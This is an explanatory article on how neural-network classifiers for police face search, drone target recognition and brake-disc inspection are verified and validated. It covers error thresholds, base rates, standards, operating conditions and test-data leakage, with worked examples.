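# Verification and Validation of Neural Network Classifiers for Biometric Identification, Target Recognition and Industrial Inspection

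## What these classifiers do and why they need special checks

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several classes. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of a great many small sums. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets the values used in those sums, adjusting them example by example until the outputs come close to the answers that people supplied. Police forces use such networks to search for faces, armed forces to pick out vehicles and weapons in sensor images, and factories to find defective parts. Anyone who plans to rely on one has to check it first. Engineers divide this work into verification, which checks that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it.

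In police work, a detective might have a still from a shop's security camera but no name for the person in it. A trained operator submits the picture to the UK's Police National Database, where software compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs and returns a list of possible matches. If one looks right, the operator passes it to an investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting. British forces and agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

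An operator watching a drone feed might see a box appear around a truck, labeled "hostile" with a score of 0.91. The truck could be carrying a launcher or hay, and the operator may have only seconds to judge. How far to trust the label depends a good deal on the weather. Maven, the US military's targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and under 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The Air Force Times recounted these figures in 2026 from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so Maven may well do better now.

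The factory case needs no operator. For example, a camera above a conveyor belt might photograph every brake disc as it passes. When the network's score for "cracked" is high enough, a jet of air pushes the disc into a reject bin without anyone looking at the photograph.

### From image to score to action

An image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The basic unit, an artificial neuron, multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed curve f:

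y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, describe a network whose activation function is the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly straight in the middle and flat at both ends. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Networks for images usually apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so a crack in the corner produces much the same response as one in the centre. The last layer produces the score, here a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.91 can be read as a 91 percent probability only if someone has checked the scores against actual outcomes.

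In face search, the network instead reduces each face to a list of numbers, and the software then scores how alike two lists are.

The threshold is the cut-off above which the system acts. Suppose that testers run the brake-disc camera on 1,000 discs, and that they already know from X-rays which 100 are cracked. (Testers call such independently established answers the ground truth.) With the threshold at 0.5, they might count this:

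| | Network rejects the disc | Network passes the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Sound (900) | 45 | 855 |

This is a confusion matrix. The miss rate is the share of cracked discs that passed, 10 out of 100, or 10 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of sound discs that were rejected, 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. NIST, the US standards institute, calculates the miss rate for one-to-one face comparison in the same way. It takes a set of photograph pairs, each showing the same person, and divides the number of pairs that score below the threshold by the total number of pairs.

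Moving the threshold changes both rates, in opposite directions. The weights stay as they were.

| Threshold | Cracked discs missed | Sound discs rejected | Share of all discs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 (2%) | 180 (20%) | 81.8% |
| 0.5 | 10 (10%) | 45 (5%) | 94.5% |
| 0.8 | 30 (30%) | 9 (1%) | 96.1% |

The threshold in the bottom row gives the best accuracy, but it also lets thirty cracked discs leave the factory. Sound discs outnumber cracked ones nine to one, so accuracy depends mostly on how the sound ones are classified. The imbalance is likely to be much greater on a real production line. If one disc in a thousand is cracked and the threshold stays at 0.5, the classifier will reject 90 cracked discs and 4,995 sound ones in a run of 100,000, so fewer than 2 percent of the rejects will be cracked.

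Measured data show the same trade-off. For its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software behind the police database against a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.91 percent of the 3,513 searches for people in the gallery. But a search with no threshold returns candidates even when the person is absent. With a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no false candidates in 3,914 searches for absent people, but it found only 91.9 percent of those who were present. With a threshold of 0.8, it returned false candidates at rates that differed between groups: in 0.04 percent of searches for White subjects, 5.5 percent for Black subjects and 9.9 percent for Black women.

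### Meeting the target and failing the users

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the difference between the two kinds of check comes down to a pair of questions: "Did I solve the problem correctly?" and "Did I solve the correct problem?" (Biometrics specialists also say "verification" when they mean comparing one face with one other. "One-to-one comparison" avoids the muddle.)

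The police database shows how a system can do well on one question and badly on the other. Suppose the requirement had been that the search returns the wanted person at least 99 percent of the time when that person is in the gallery. The Home Office reports a rate of over 99 percent at the setting police use, so the software would have passed.

In September 2024 UK police chiefs learned that their facial recognition system was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced any possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Forces complained, and the council reversed the change a month later. The two percentages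 include wrong matches as well as right ones, so they don't show how many of the lost leads were good. They do suggest that no threshold on this software gave the police both a tolerable false alarm rate for every group and a list they found useful. A requirement about finding people who are in the gallery could not have revealed this.

The test images were also easier to match than those police often work with. The National Physical Laboratory used images of 401 volunteers whose faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. According to its report, the threshold may need tuning as image quality changes. Police search with images from security cameras, doorbells and phones. Inspectors who reviewed these searches in Britain found that some images were blurred or showed several faces, and that some investigators did not know a result is intelligence rather than evidence, according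 to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage. In Florida, the same mistake led to wrongful arrests when police treated candidate matches as probable cause, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026).

For the purposes of verification, an officer's mistake is not a fault of the network. But validation covers how the software is used as well as the software itself, so a list that officers predictably misread is a defect in the system they are part of.

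### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Engineers assure conventional software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. A requirement such as "reject any disc with a crack longer than 2 mm" becomes a few lines of code, which a reviewer can read and a tester can run through every branch. A trained network has no lines of code that correspond to the requirement. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review for the car industry, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) noted that a network may hold hundreds of millions of weights. They concluded that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, two techniques in the car-safety standard ISO 26262, do not apply to it. A reviewer can still inspect the program that runs the network, and Mackall and colleagues limited their code checks to that program, but such checks do not detect bad weights, which a correct program will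 run without error.

Often there is no written rule for the right answer. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Laura Pullum, a specialist in software assurance, discusses a survey of machine-learning engineers. The engineers named the lack of an "oracle", a way to determine the correct output for each input, as one of their main difficulties. People can label a photograph of a cracked disc, but they struggle to define "cracked" for every photograph the camera might take, which is a large part of why the factory wanted a learned classifier.

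A network's behaviour also depends heavily on the data it learned from. An experimental US Air Force target recogniser was trained on data from a sensor looking for a single missile at a slant, and it did well in those conditions. It was then given data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Major General Daniel Simpson put its accuracy there at "maybe about 25 percent", in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021). The 90 percent in the headline was the program's own confidence, not a measured success rate, so an operator would have seen a high score in both conditions. Simpson's numbers are rough and he gave no sample size, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Collecting more data helps only if it covers the missing conditions, and as Pullum points out, nobody can give a strong guarantee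 that a data set is large enough.

A neural network's output can change sharply after a slight change in the input, so passing on two similar photographs proves little about a third that lies between them. By contrast, an engineer who loads a steel beam with 10 tonnes and then with 12 can reasonably estimate how it would behave under 11. Attackers can also search for slight changes that alter a network's output, and the results are known as adversarial inputs. Mackall and colleagues already wanted engineers to check the output between known data points for "unexpected jumps", but they had in mind a flight-control network with a modest number of inputs. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million positions at which something can change, so no tester can check all the cases in between by hand.

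Using copies of the same network makes all of this worse. If two human inspectors each miss 10 percent of cracked discs, and their lapses are unrelated, about 1 percent of cracked discs will get past both. If two copies of a network with the same miss rate check the same photographs, 10 percent will still get through, because both copies miss the same discs. Safety engineers call this common cause failure. It can also affect many sites at once. Every British police force that searches the national database uses the same algorithm, so they all share its weaknesses. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and found none that focused on defending against common cause failure.

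### NASA's flight controllers and the 2007 guidance

Engineers first had to take these questions seriously when working on aircraft. Around 2000, NASA was developing a flight control system that used neural networks to keep a damaged aeroplane flying by compensating for a stuck rudder or a missing surface. One network was trained on the ground and then fixed, while another kept learning in flight. Mackall and colleagues' report for this project dealt mainly with the fixed kind. Their checks still look sensible. They included examining the training set, keeping outputs within valid ranges, confirming that the weights had not changed when loaded into the aircraft, and finally testing with a pilot at the controls. At about the same time, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003), in *Verification and validation of neural networks*, observed that such networks did not fit the existing ways of developing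 and certifying software.

Flight tests supported this caution. In early 2006 NASA tested a network that learned during flight on a heavily modified F-15. The team locked one of the tail surfaces that control pitch and roll, and two test pilots flew in formation with and without the network. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that the pitch response generally improved, but that the aircraft tended to rock from side to side as the pilot's corrections added to the motion. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, a later NASA team, wrote in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that the earlier results showed promise for destabilising damage but "little or no improvement" for failed control surfaces. NASA could take the risk of testing the network in flight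 because engineers had capped its weights and put safety monitors on a separate processor, so the aircraft's safety did not depend on the network.

The same research produced a handbook, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks*, which Pullum, Taylor and Darrah published in 2007. Taylor had announced it in *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks*, an earlier collection of promising techniques. The handbook supplements IEEE 1012-1998, the professional standard for checking software, which IEEE has since revised. The handbook sets out tasks for neural networks under each of the standard's processes, from acquisition to maintenance. It also covers matters that a conventional test plan would leave out, such as analysis of the training set, version control for training runs, and monitoring of the network in operation.

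The guidance let a project team fit a neural network into its existing process and know what to ask of a supplier, but it gave no method for the much larger networks that came later. The three networks on the F-15 had 23 adjustable weights in total, so engineers could study each weight after a flight, which nobody can do for a network with hundreds of millions. Pullum later judged that much in the books of that period remains relevant, but that the additional problems of deep learning (networks with many layers) remain unsolved.

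For a classifier of faces, vehicles or brake discs, the work now runs in this order:

1. Write requirements that a test can settle.
2. Collect test data that match the intended use, and keep them away from the developers.
3. Work out how many test cases the claim needs.
4. Search for the worst errors, and prove limits on them where a proof is feasible.
5. Test the operator and the network together in realistic conditions.
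6. Decide on release, and keep watching the system in use.

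## Setting requirements that a test can settle

A factory manager who asks for "a camera that catches cracked discs" has stated a purpose, but a tester can't pass or fail a camera against it until someone decides where the camera will work, which errors do harm, and how many of those errors the users can tolerate. A law or contract may already have settled some of these questions, so it makes sense to find out first which documents apply and how binding each one is.

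### Which documents bind, and how far

A law, such as the EU AI Act, binds everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can penalise those who break it. A departmental policy, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, binds the department's own people and applies to suppliers mainly through their contracts. A consensus standard is a text that a committee of engineers, companies and officials has agreed on. Nobody has to follow it until a law, policy or contract cites it. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, the IEEE standard for verification and validation, states that "Use of an IEEE Standard is wholly voluntary" (IEEE, 2005). Guidance is advice, so a reader may take a different approach, though a regulator may well ask why.

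The force of a standard depends on who cites it and how. IEEE 603 contains criteria for the safety systems of nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* explains that a federal regulation incorporates the 2018 edition by reference, so plant operators must comply with it. By contrast, the NRC's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorses the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, with clarifications and exceptions, as a method that NRC staff accept, so operators may propose a different one.

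IEEE has replaced that edition three times since. The endorsement dates from July 2013, and the NRC guide list *Power Reactors (Division 1)* still showed no later revision at the end of 2025. If a contract requires "IEEE 1012" without giving a date, the parties may therefore disagree about which edition they meant.

### The general standards in late 2026

The active edition is IEEE 1012-2024, which IEEE (2025) approved in November 2024 and published in August 2025. It covers systems and hardware as well as software, and the keywords that IEEE attached to its 309 pages include "machine learning". The work it requires depends on an integrity level, a grade for how much harm a failure could do. The 2004 edition offered this scheme as an example, and allowed projects to use their own:

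| Level | If the software fails | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grave consequences, such as loss of life | None possible |
| 3 | Serious consequences, such as permanent injury | Partial to complete |
| 2 | Minor consequences | Complete |
| 1 | Negligible consequences | Not required |

A higher level requires more tasks and stricter ones. At level 4, for example, the team might document its hazard analysis formally and consider failures in each module, while at level 3 it might consider only the significant failures and record them informally during a design review. A brake-disc camera would probably belong at level 4 if it were the only check for cracked discs before they went into use. A pressure test later on the production line could lower it to level 3.

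The 2004 text assigns a tool that generates code the same level as the code it generates. The program that trains a network should arguably have the same level as the network, since it produces the weights.

IEEE has recommended these levels to NIST for grading AI systems by their effect on people. The grading helps a buyer decide how much checking to pay for, but it doesn't guarantee the result. The 2004 edition warns that a project can meet all its criteria and still suffer loss of life or mission failure.

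The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI. ISO published *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) in November 2025 as a technical specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It gives requirements and guidance for applying an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. Testers start from the risks of the particular system and choose techniques to suit them. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from SGS, a company that sells testing and certification, lists data quality and model testing among the subjects covered.

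Part 3 covers mathematical proof, simulation and statistical evaluation, which complement testing as ways of checking a system. Its progress has been slower. ISO's members voted on a final draft, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), in the summer of 2025, and it went back to the committee in October. ISO registered a second draft for approval in February 2026, and the text was still on sale as a draft in August. The 2025 draft explicitly does not specify one approach for all AI systems.

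Neither IEEE 1012 nor the 42119 series sets a numerical pass mark for a classifier, so the numbers have to come from the intended use. (Functional safety standards, which cover protective control systems, do set failure targets.) IEEE 1012 is a process standard, and its 2004 edition left each project to define what counts as a reasonable body of evidence. A factory could carry out every task in the standard on a network that misses 40 percent of cracked discs, provided that the users had agreed to that rate.

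### Describing the operating conditions

An error rate means little without its test conditions. The US Air Force's experimental recogniser, for example, did well or badly depending on the sensor and its viewing angle.

A system's operating conditions are the stated range of sensors, scenes, weather, populations and tasks for which it is approved. For a drone, they would include the camera, height, viewing angle, visibility and kinds of vehicle on the road. For face search, they would include the number of pixels between the eyes, the pose and the age of the photograph. Engineers who work on cars and aircraft call this description an operational design domain.

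Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, divide the description of operating conditions into the range of each parameter and the relations between parameters. The relations are harder to write down. Suppose a drone's classifier works at heights up to 3,000 metres in clear air, and at low heights in haze with visibility down to 2 kilometres. A requirement that lists "height up to 3,000 metres" and "visibility of at least 2 kilometres" also allows flight at 3,000 metres in haze, where the classifier may be useless. Experts usually write these descriptions early in a project, before much data is available, and Christensen and colleagues argue that experts can hardly specify the relations in advance for processes as complex as weather.

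Their alternative is to derive the conditions from records already collected. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured parameters, such as height and visibility, scaled to comparable ranges. The method places a bell-shaped curve over every point that belongs inside the operating conditions. The curve has the value 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, the method combines the values α₁, α₂ and so on from all the curves into one number:

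α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − αₙ(x))

If two recorded flights lie near x and their curves have the values 0.6 and 0.5 there, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a cut-off of 0.7, x counts as inside, although neither flight would be enough on its own. The cut-off comes from a separate batch of records known to be inside and a documented limit on how many of them the method may wrongly exclude. If a record known to be outside gets too high a value, the method narrows the curve that contributes most to its value, and repeats this until every record known to be outside falls below a set limit.

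A straight-sided envelope around all the records could include the hazy, high-altitude corner even if nobody had flown there, whereas the curves include it only if there are records nearby. The order in which the records arrive doesn't affect the region, which helps an auditor repeat the calculation.

Christensen and colleagues tried the method on synthetic data and one aviation case, so its value for face search or factory inspection is untested. The region also covers only recorded conditions, which may not include all those the users need, and more trials of the method won't change that. For example, the region will leave out winter if all the flights took place in summer, and it can't account for dust on the lens if nobody measured it. The method seems most useful as a check on an expert's description. Where the expert's range goes beyond the data, the team must either collect more data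 or narrow the approval.

### Connecting each error to a harm

A hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to the errors that could contribute to it. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely within the US Department of Defense, adapts its terms from the military safety standard MIL-STD-882E. It defines a harm as an undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or the mission, a hazard as a condition that can lead to a harm, and a mishap as an event that results in one. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

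On the drone feed, a harmless truck labeled "hostile" is a hazard. The strike on it would be the mishap, and the deaths would be the harm. Separating them is useful because something can often interrupt the sequence, such as a second sensor or an operator with time to look again. The same kind of error can also matter far more in one use than in another:

| Use | Error | Hazard | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
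| Police search | Wrong person on the list | An officer treats the match as evidence | Wrongful arrest |
| Police search | Wanted person missing from the list | Investigators drop a good lead | The offender stays free |
| Drone feed | False alarm | A harmless truck carries a "hostile" label | Civilian deaths |
| Drone feed | Miss | A launcher carries no label | An attack on friendly troops |
| Brake discs | Miss | A cracked disc goes into a car | A crash |
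| Brake discs | False alarm | A sound disc lands in the reject bin | The cost of a disc |

Once a team has traced an error to a harm, it can often work out a limit. Suppose that the factory makes 1.2 million discs a year, of which one in a thousand is cracked, and that one in twenty of the cracked discs that reach a car will fail on the road. There are then 1,200 cracked discs a year. With a miss rate of 10 percent, 120 of them leave the factory and about six fail. If the maker decides that it can accept no more than one such failure a year, the miss rate m must satisfy

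1,200 × m × 1/20 ≤ 1

which gives a limit of about 1.7 percent. The brake-disc network missed 2 percent even at a threshold of 0.3, where it also rejected a fifth of the sound discs. So the maker needs a better network or another kind of check, and it has learned this before paying for a large trial.

Some of the inputs, such as the one in twenty, will be rough estimates, and the analysis should record them because the limit depends on them. Setting the limit also means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and a tester has no special authority to decide that. Kapusta and colleagues build their framework around "unacceptable risk" because nobody can show that a system is entirely free of risk. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 has the buyer, the supplier, the developer and any independent authority agree on the integrity level, and the same people should probably agree on the error limits.

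### Why half the alarms can be wrong

The operator watching the drone feed wants to know how likely a truck labeled "hostile" is to be hostile. As with the cracked discs, that probability depends on the two error rates and on how rare hostile vehicles are.

Suppose the drone observes 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are hostile. Its classifier has a miss rate of 5 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

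- Of the 20 hostile vehicles it misses 1 and flags 19.
- Of the 980 harmless vehicles it flags 2 percent, or about 20.

The operator therefore sees about 39 alarms, and about half of them are false. A lower miss rate would hardly help, because even if the classifier caught all 20 hostile vehicles, there would still be about 20 false alarms.

Now suppose that the operator has only seconds to decide, and that the users want 95 percent of alarms to be right. With 19 correct alarms, they can accept F false ones, where

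19 / (19 + F) = 0.95

so F = 1. One false alarm among 980 harmless vehicles is a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, a twentieth of what the classifier achieves. More generally, if p is the share of vehicles that are hostile, m the miss rate and q the share of alarms that must be right, the highest acceptable false alarm rate is

f = p(1 − m)(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. If the miss rate rose to 30 percent, there would be only 14 correct alarms. The false alarm rate would then have to fall further, to about 0.075 percent, to keep 95 percent of alarms correct.

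The share of hostile vehicles matters more than either adjustment. With the same classifier, the results would be:

| Hostile vehicles per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | False alarm rate needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 49% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% | 1.25% |

A test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles is convenient for measuring both error rates, but it would make the alarms look even more reliable, with about 98 percent of them right. A developer therefore cannot promise that 95 percent of alarms will be right without knowing where the drone will fly. The developer can promise a miss rate and a false alarm rate in stated conditions, but even those may change with the mix of vehicles, since a road full of farm machinery may produce more false alarms than a road full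 of small cars. The users have to supply the expected share of hostile vehicles, and a cautious team will calculate with the lowest share it considers plausible.

The 2 percent classifier may still be useful. If it selects vehicles for an analyst to examine without time pressure, it reduces 1,000 vehicles to 39 and misses only one hostile vehicle. A requirement of 0.1 percent could rule out a helpful tool for that role. But if its labels go to someone who must decide within seconds whether to fire, the classifier is a serious hazard because half of those labels are wrong.

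### Rewriting "95% accurate"

Requirements for classifiers often take forms like these:

| Requirement | Why a test can't settle it |
|---|---|
| "The system shall be 95% accurate." | It gives no conditions and no mix of vehicles, and it treats both errors alike. |
| "The system shall detect hostile vehicles in all weather." | It gives no rate, and nobody can test all weather. |
| "The system shall perform as well as a human analyst." | Analysts differ, and so does the time they get for each image. |
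| "The system shall minimise false alarms." | A tester has no figure at which to pass it. |

The accuracy requirement may be the most misleading, although it looks the most exact. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are hostile, a network that never raises an alarm classifies 98 percent of the vehicles correctly, so it passes comfortably while missing all 20 hostile ones.

For the drone whose operator has only seconds, the requirement might become:

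> At the threshold fixed for release, the classifier shall meet the limits below for vehicles that the drone's infrared camera views from a height of 500 to 2,000 metres, at 30 to 60 degrees below the horizon, in visibility of at least 5 kilometres. It shall miss no more than 5 percent of launchers of the types on the attached list. It shall flag no more than 0.1 percent of all other vehicles, counting each vehicle once per pass. It shall meet both limits by day and by night, and the second limit separately for trucks, buses and farm vehicles. Outside the stated heights, angles and visibility, the display shall show no label. The test shall demonstrate each limit with 95 percent confidence.

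These figures are invented, but two test teams could apply them independently and agree on what to count. The list of launcher types replaces the word "hostile" because a camera can record a vehicle's shape but not which side operates it. The confidence level accounts for chance in the selection of test vehicles.

The requirement says "once per pass" because a camera sees the same vehicle in many frames. If the false alarm rate is 2 percent per frame and one flagged frame is enough for an alarm, the rate per vehicle over ten frames could be as high as 18 percent if the errors were unrelated. Neighbouring frames look alike and tend to produce the same errors, so the true rate would probably be between 2 and 18 percent. The supplier and the buyer need to agree on whether the required rate is per frame or per vehicle.

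Separate false alarm limits for each kind of vehicle prevent a low overall average from hiding a high rate for one kind. If buses made up 5 percent of harmless traffic, and the classifier flagged 2 percent of buses and no other harmless vehicles, its overall false alarm rate would be 0.1 percent.

If no available classifier can meet the requirement, the buyer can narrow the operating conditions, add another sensor, or give the classifier the less demanding job of picking out vehicles for an analyst. Relaxing the 0.1 percent limit without changing the job would mean accepting more strikes on harmless vehicles, and whoever approves the change should know that.

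### Carrying the requirement through development

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Down the left arm, requirements become a design and then code. Up the right arm, tests check first the parts and then the whole against the requirements opposite them. The V has no obvious place for training data. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing autonomous flight software, published a W-shaped version for machine learning. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, worked through the parts that the first study had left open, using a camera system that looks for other aircraft. These are the steps:

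1. **Requirements management.** The team writes the requirements for the whole system and allocates some of them to the network. The limits on misses and false alarms belong here.
2. **Data management.** The team collects, labels and processes images to suit those requirements. It divides them into a set for training, a set for comparing candidate networks and a set for the final test. (Machine-learning engineers call the middle one the validation set, a different use of the word.)
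3. **Learning process management.** Before training starts, the team chooses the measures of performance, the kinds of network to try, the rule for selecting among them, and the computers and software to use.
4. **Model training.** The team trains candidates, compares them and adjusts them until it has one network to put forward.
5. **Learning process verification.** The team runs that network on the test set. It estimates how well the network will do on new images and passes the failures it finds to the safety assessment.
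6. **Model implementation.** The team converts the network to run on the equipment that will carry it.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** The team checks running time and memory on that equipment, confirms that the error rates still hold, and fits the network into the larger system.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** Reviewers check that the team used the data correctly throughout, and that the data were complete and representative enough for the requirements.
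9. **Requirements verification.** The team checks the network against the requirements allocated to it, and then the whole system against its own.

Training is at the bottom of the first V and implementation at the bottom of the second. The second V matters because implementation can change the network's results, but it is easy to neglect because the network has already passed a test by then. Engineers usually train a network on large computers, but it may have to run on a small processor in a drone or above a conveyor belt, and they might round its weights to save memory. A truck that scored 0.801 before the rounding could score 0.799 after it, and the network would then miss the truck if the threshold were 0.8. A team that measured the miss rate only in step 5 would not detect this error.

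The W also partly addresses the problem of tracing requirements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) attributes the difficulty of tracing links between a network's design, its data and its trained weights to complexity, opacity, randomness and size. A reviewer following the W can trace the limit on false alarms for buses to the bus images in the data, and from there to a test result on the final equipment, although the weights in between remain unexplained.

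Neither EASA study makes any of this binding, and the report by Cima and colleagues carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about future certification. A factory or police force could still use the sequence, since most of the steps are not specific to aviation. It would have to set its own error limits, because the W contains none. A team that enters "95% accurate" in step 1 can complete all nine steps and still deliver a classifier that never raises an alarm.

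## Collecting test data and keeping it independent

A limit on misses or false alarms applies to faces, vehicles or discs that the network has not yet processed, so testers have to check it on a sample. The results support a claim that the network meets the limit if the sample resembles the stated operating conditions, someone has established the correct answers independently, and the sample played no part in building the network. A large network can memorise its training images, so even a perfect score on them does not show how well it will classify new ones.

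### Four datasets and who may see them

In the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), also known as Manual 5000.101, the US military adds an independent test set to the three datasets of the W-shaped process:

| Dataset | What it is for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the network's weights | Developers and testers |
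| Validation | Comparing settings and tracking how well the network is learning | Developers and testers |
| Test | Measuring the trained network | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Estimating how the network will do in operation | Testers only |

Developers reuse the validation set many times, so the network gradually comes to fit it, even though the training program never uses it to set weights. The test set may come from the same population as the training data, so it can have the same gaps.

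Testers need the developers' data to check it for overlap with the independent test set. The test organisations withhold that set from the developers, who could otherwise adjust the network until it passed, perhaps without meaning to. The program manager and the test organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help withhold it.

The manual requires the independent set to include new kinds of example as well as familiar ones. The Air Force recogniser that scored about 25 percent with an unfamiliar sensor and angle would probably have done well on a held-out share of its own data. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), test data that are too similar to the training data omit conditions the system will encounter, while data that are too different can make the network fail without the testers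 learning much. For the drone, useful additions might be roads in another region or an unfamiliar make of tractor.

The independent set must also include faulty inputs, because cameras freeze, lenses get dirty and files arrive damaged. A classifier with no class for "unusable picture" will put such an image into one of its ordinary classes, sometimes with a high score. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, searched a face training set of two million people for the people in a public test set and found 510 apparent matches. In about a third of these, the training image was a blank crop, a plain colour or a blur, with no recognisable face.

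The manual requires that the independent set share no instances with the other three sets. Two photographs of one truck, taken a second apart, are arguably different instances, so a team could follow the rule as worded and still get a misleading result.

### How results become falsely good

Data leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the network during development. The simplest cause is near-duplicate images. Suppose the factory photographs each brake disc five times, and a developer shuffles all the photographs and sets a fifth of them aside for testing. Nearly every disc in the test set will also appear in the training set, so the network can recognise the disc by its scratches and output the label it memorised. The team should keep all photographs of a disc in the same set, and do the same with all video frames from a flight. To detect leakage in an existing split,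 testers can search the training set for the closest image to each test image and inspect the closest pairs by eye. Perceptual hashing speeds up the search by reducing each image to a short code that hardly changes when someone resizes or compresses the file.

Leakage is harder to find when the photographs differ but show the same person. Dai and colleagues needed a cut-off for the similarity score that would indicate that a test subject was in the training data. Even someone absent from the training data will have a lookalike among two million faces, so they measured how high absent people could score. They took 4,000 people from the training set, hid each person's own entry and recorded the best match among everyone else. They then chose a cut-off that only 0.1 percent of absent people would exceed. They used matching software trained on a different collection, because a network responds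 differently to people it was trained on.

By this measure, 89 percent of the 93,431 people in MS1MV3, a large public face collection, were also in the training set. Dai and colleagues then removed those people, along with some duplicate entries, and tested the same network again:

| False match rate | Miss rate, all people | Miss rate, overlapping people removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% |
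| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% |

Training teaches a network to distinguish the people in its training set, so two of them rarely get a high similarity score. A threshold set on those people to give one false match in a million is therefore too low, at 0.34 instead of 0.53, and fewer genuine pairs fall below it. A system using this threshold would accept strangers more often than its users expect.

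Random subsets of the same size had about the same miss rate as the full collection, so the smaller number of people doesn't explain the rise. But people missing from a collection of two million may be harder to match for other reasons, such as poorer photographs, which may explain part of the fourteenfold increase. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, avoided this problem by training networks on equally large sets with and without the test subjects. Dai and colleagues put the resulting bias at 0.04 to 1.01 percentage points, which is much smaller but refers to overall accuracy rather than misses at a strict threshold.

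A supplier's assurance that the training and test data don't overlap isn't enough. The makers of the two-million-person set reported removing everyone who appeared in IJB-C, a widely used test set, but Dai and colleagues estimate from a manual check that about 10 percent of IJB-C's subjects remained. Leakage can also distort a choice between suppliers. At the strictest setting, one network's miss rate was less than a third of another's on the full collection, but about two thirds of the other's after the overlapping people were removed.

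Repeatedly tuning a network against the same test set leaks information about that set, even when the developers never see its images. Suppose 20 versions of the brake-disc network all truly miss 10 percent of cracked discs, and a team tests each on the same 100 cracked discs. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best-scoring one will probably miss only about five discs, and the team will choose it and report a 5 percent miss rate. The team can detect the problem by logging every run against the test set, or by testing the chosen version on a fresh set, where its miss rate should return to about 10 percent.

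It also helps to set the pass criteria before reading any results. Chrabot published a record of when each criterion was set for *Task-Based Evaluation of Raw Radar Data Compression* (2026). According to the record, one was set after the computer had written out the first results but before anyone had read them.

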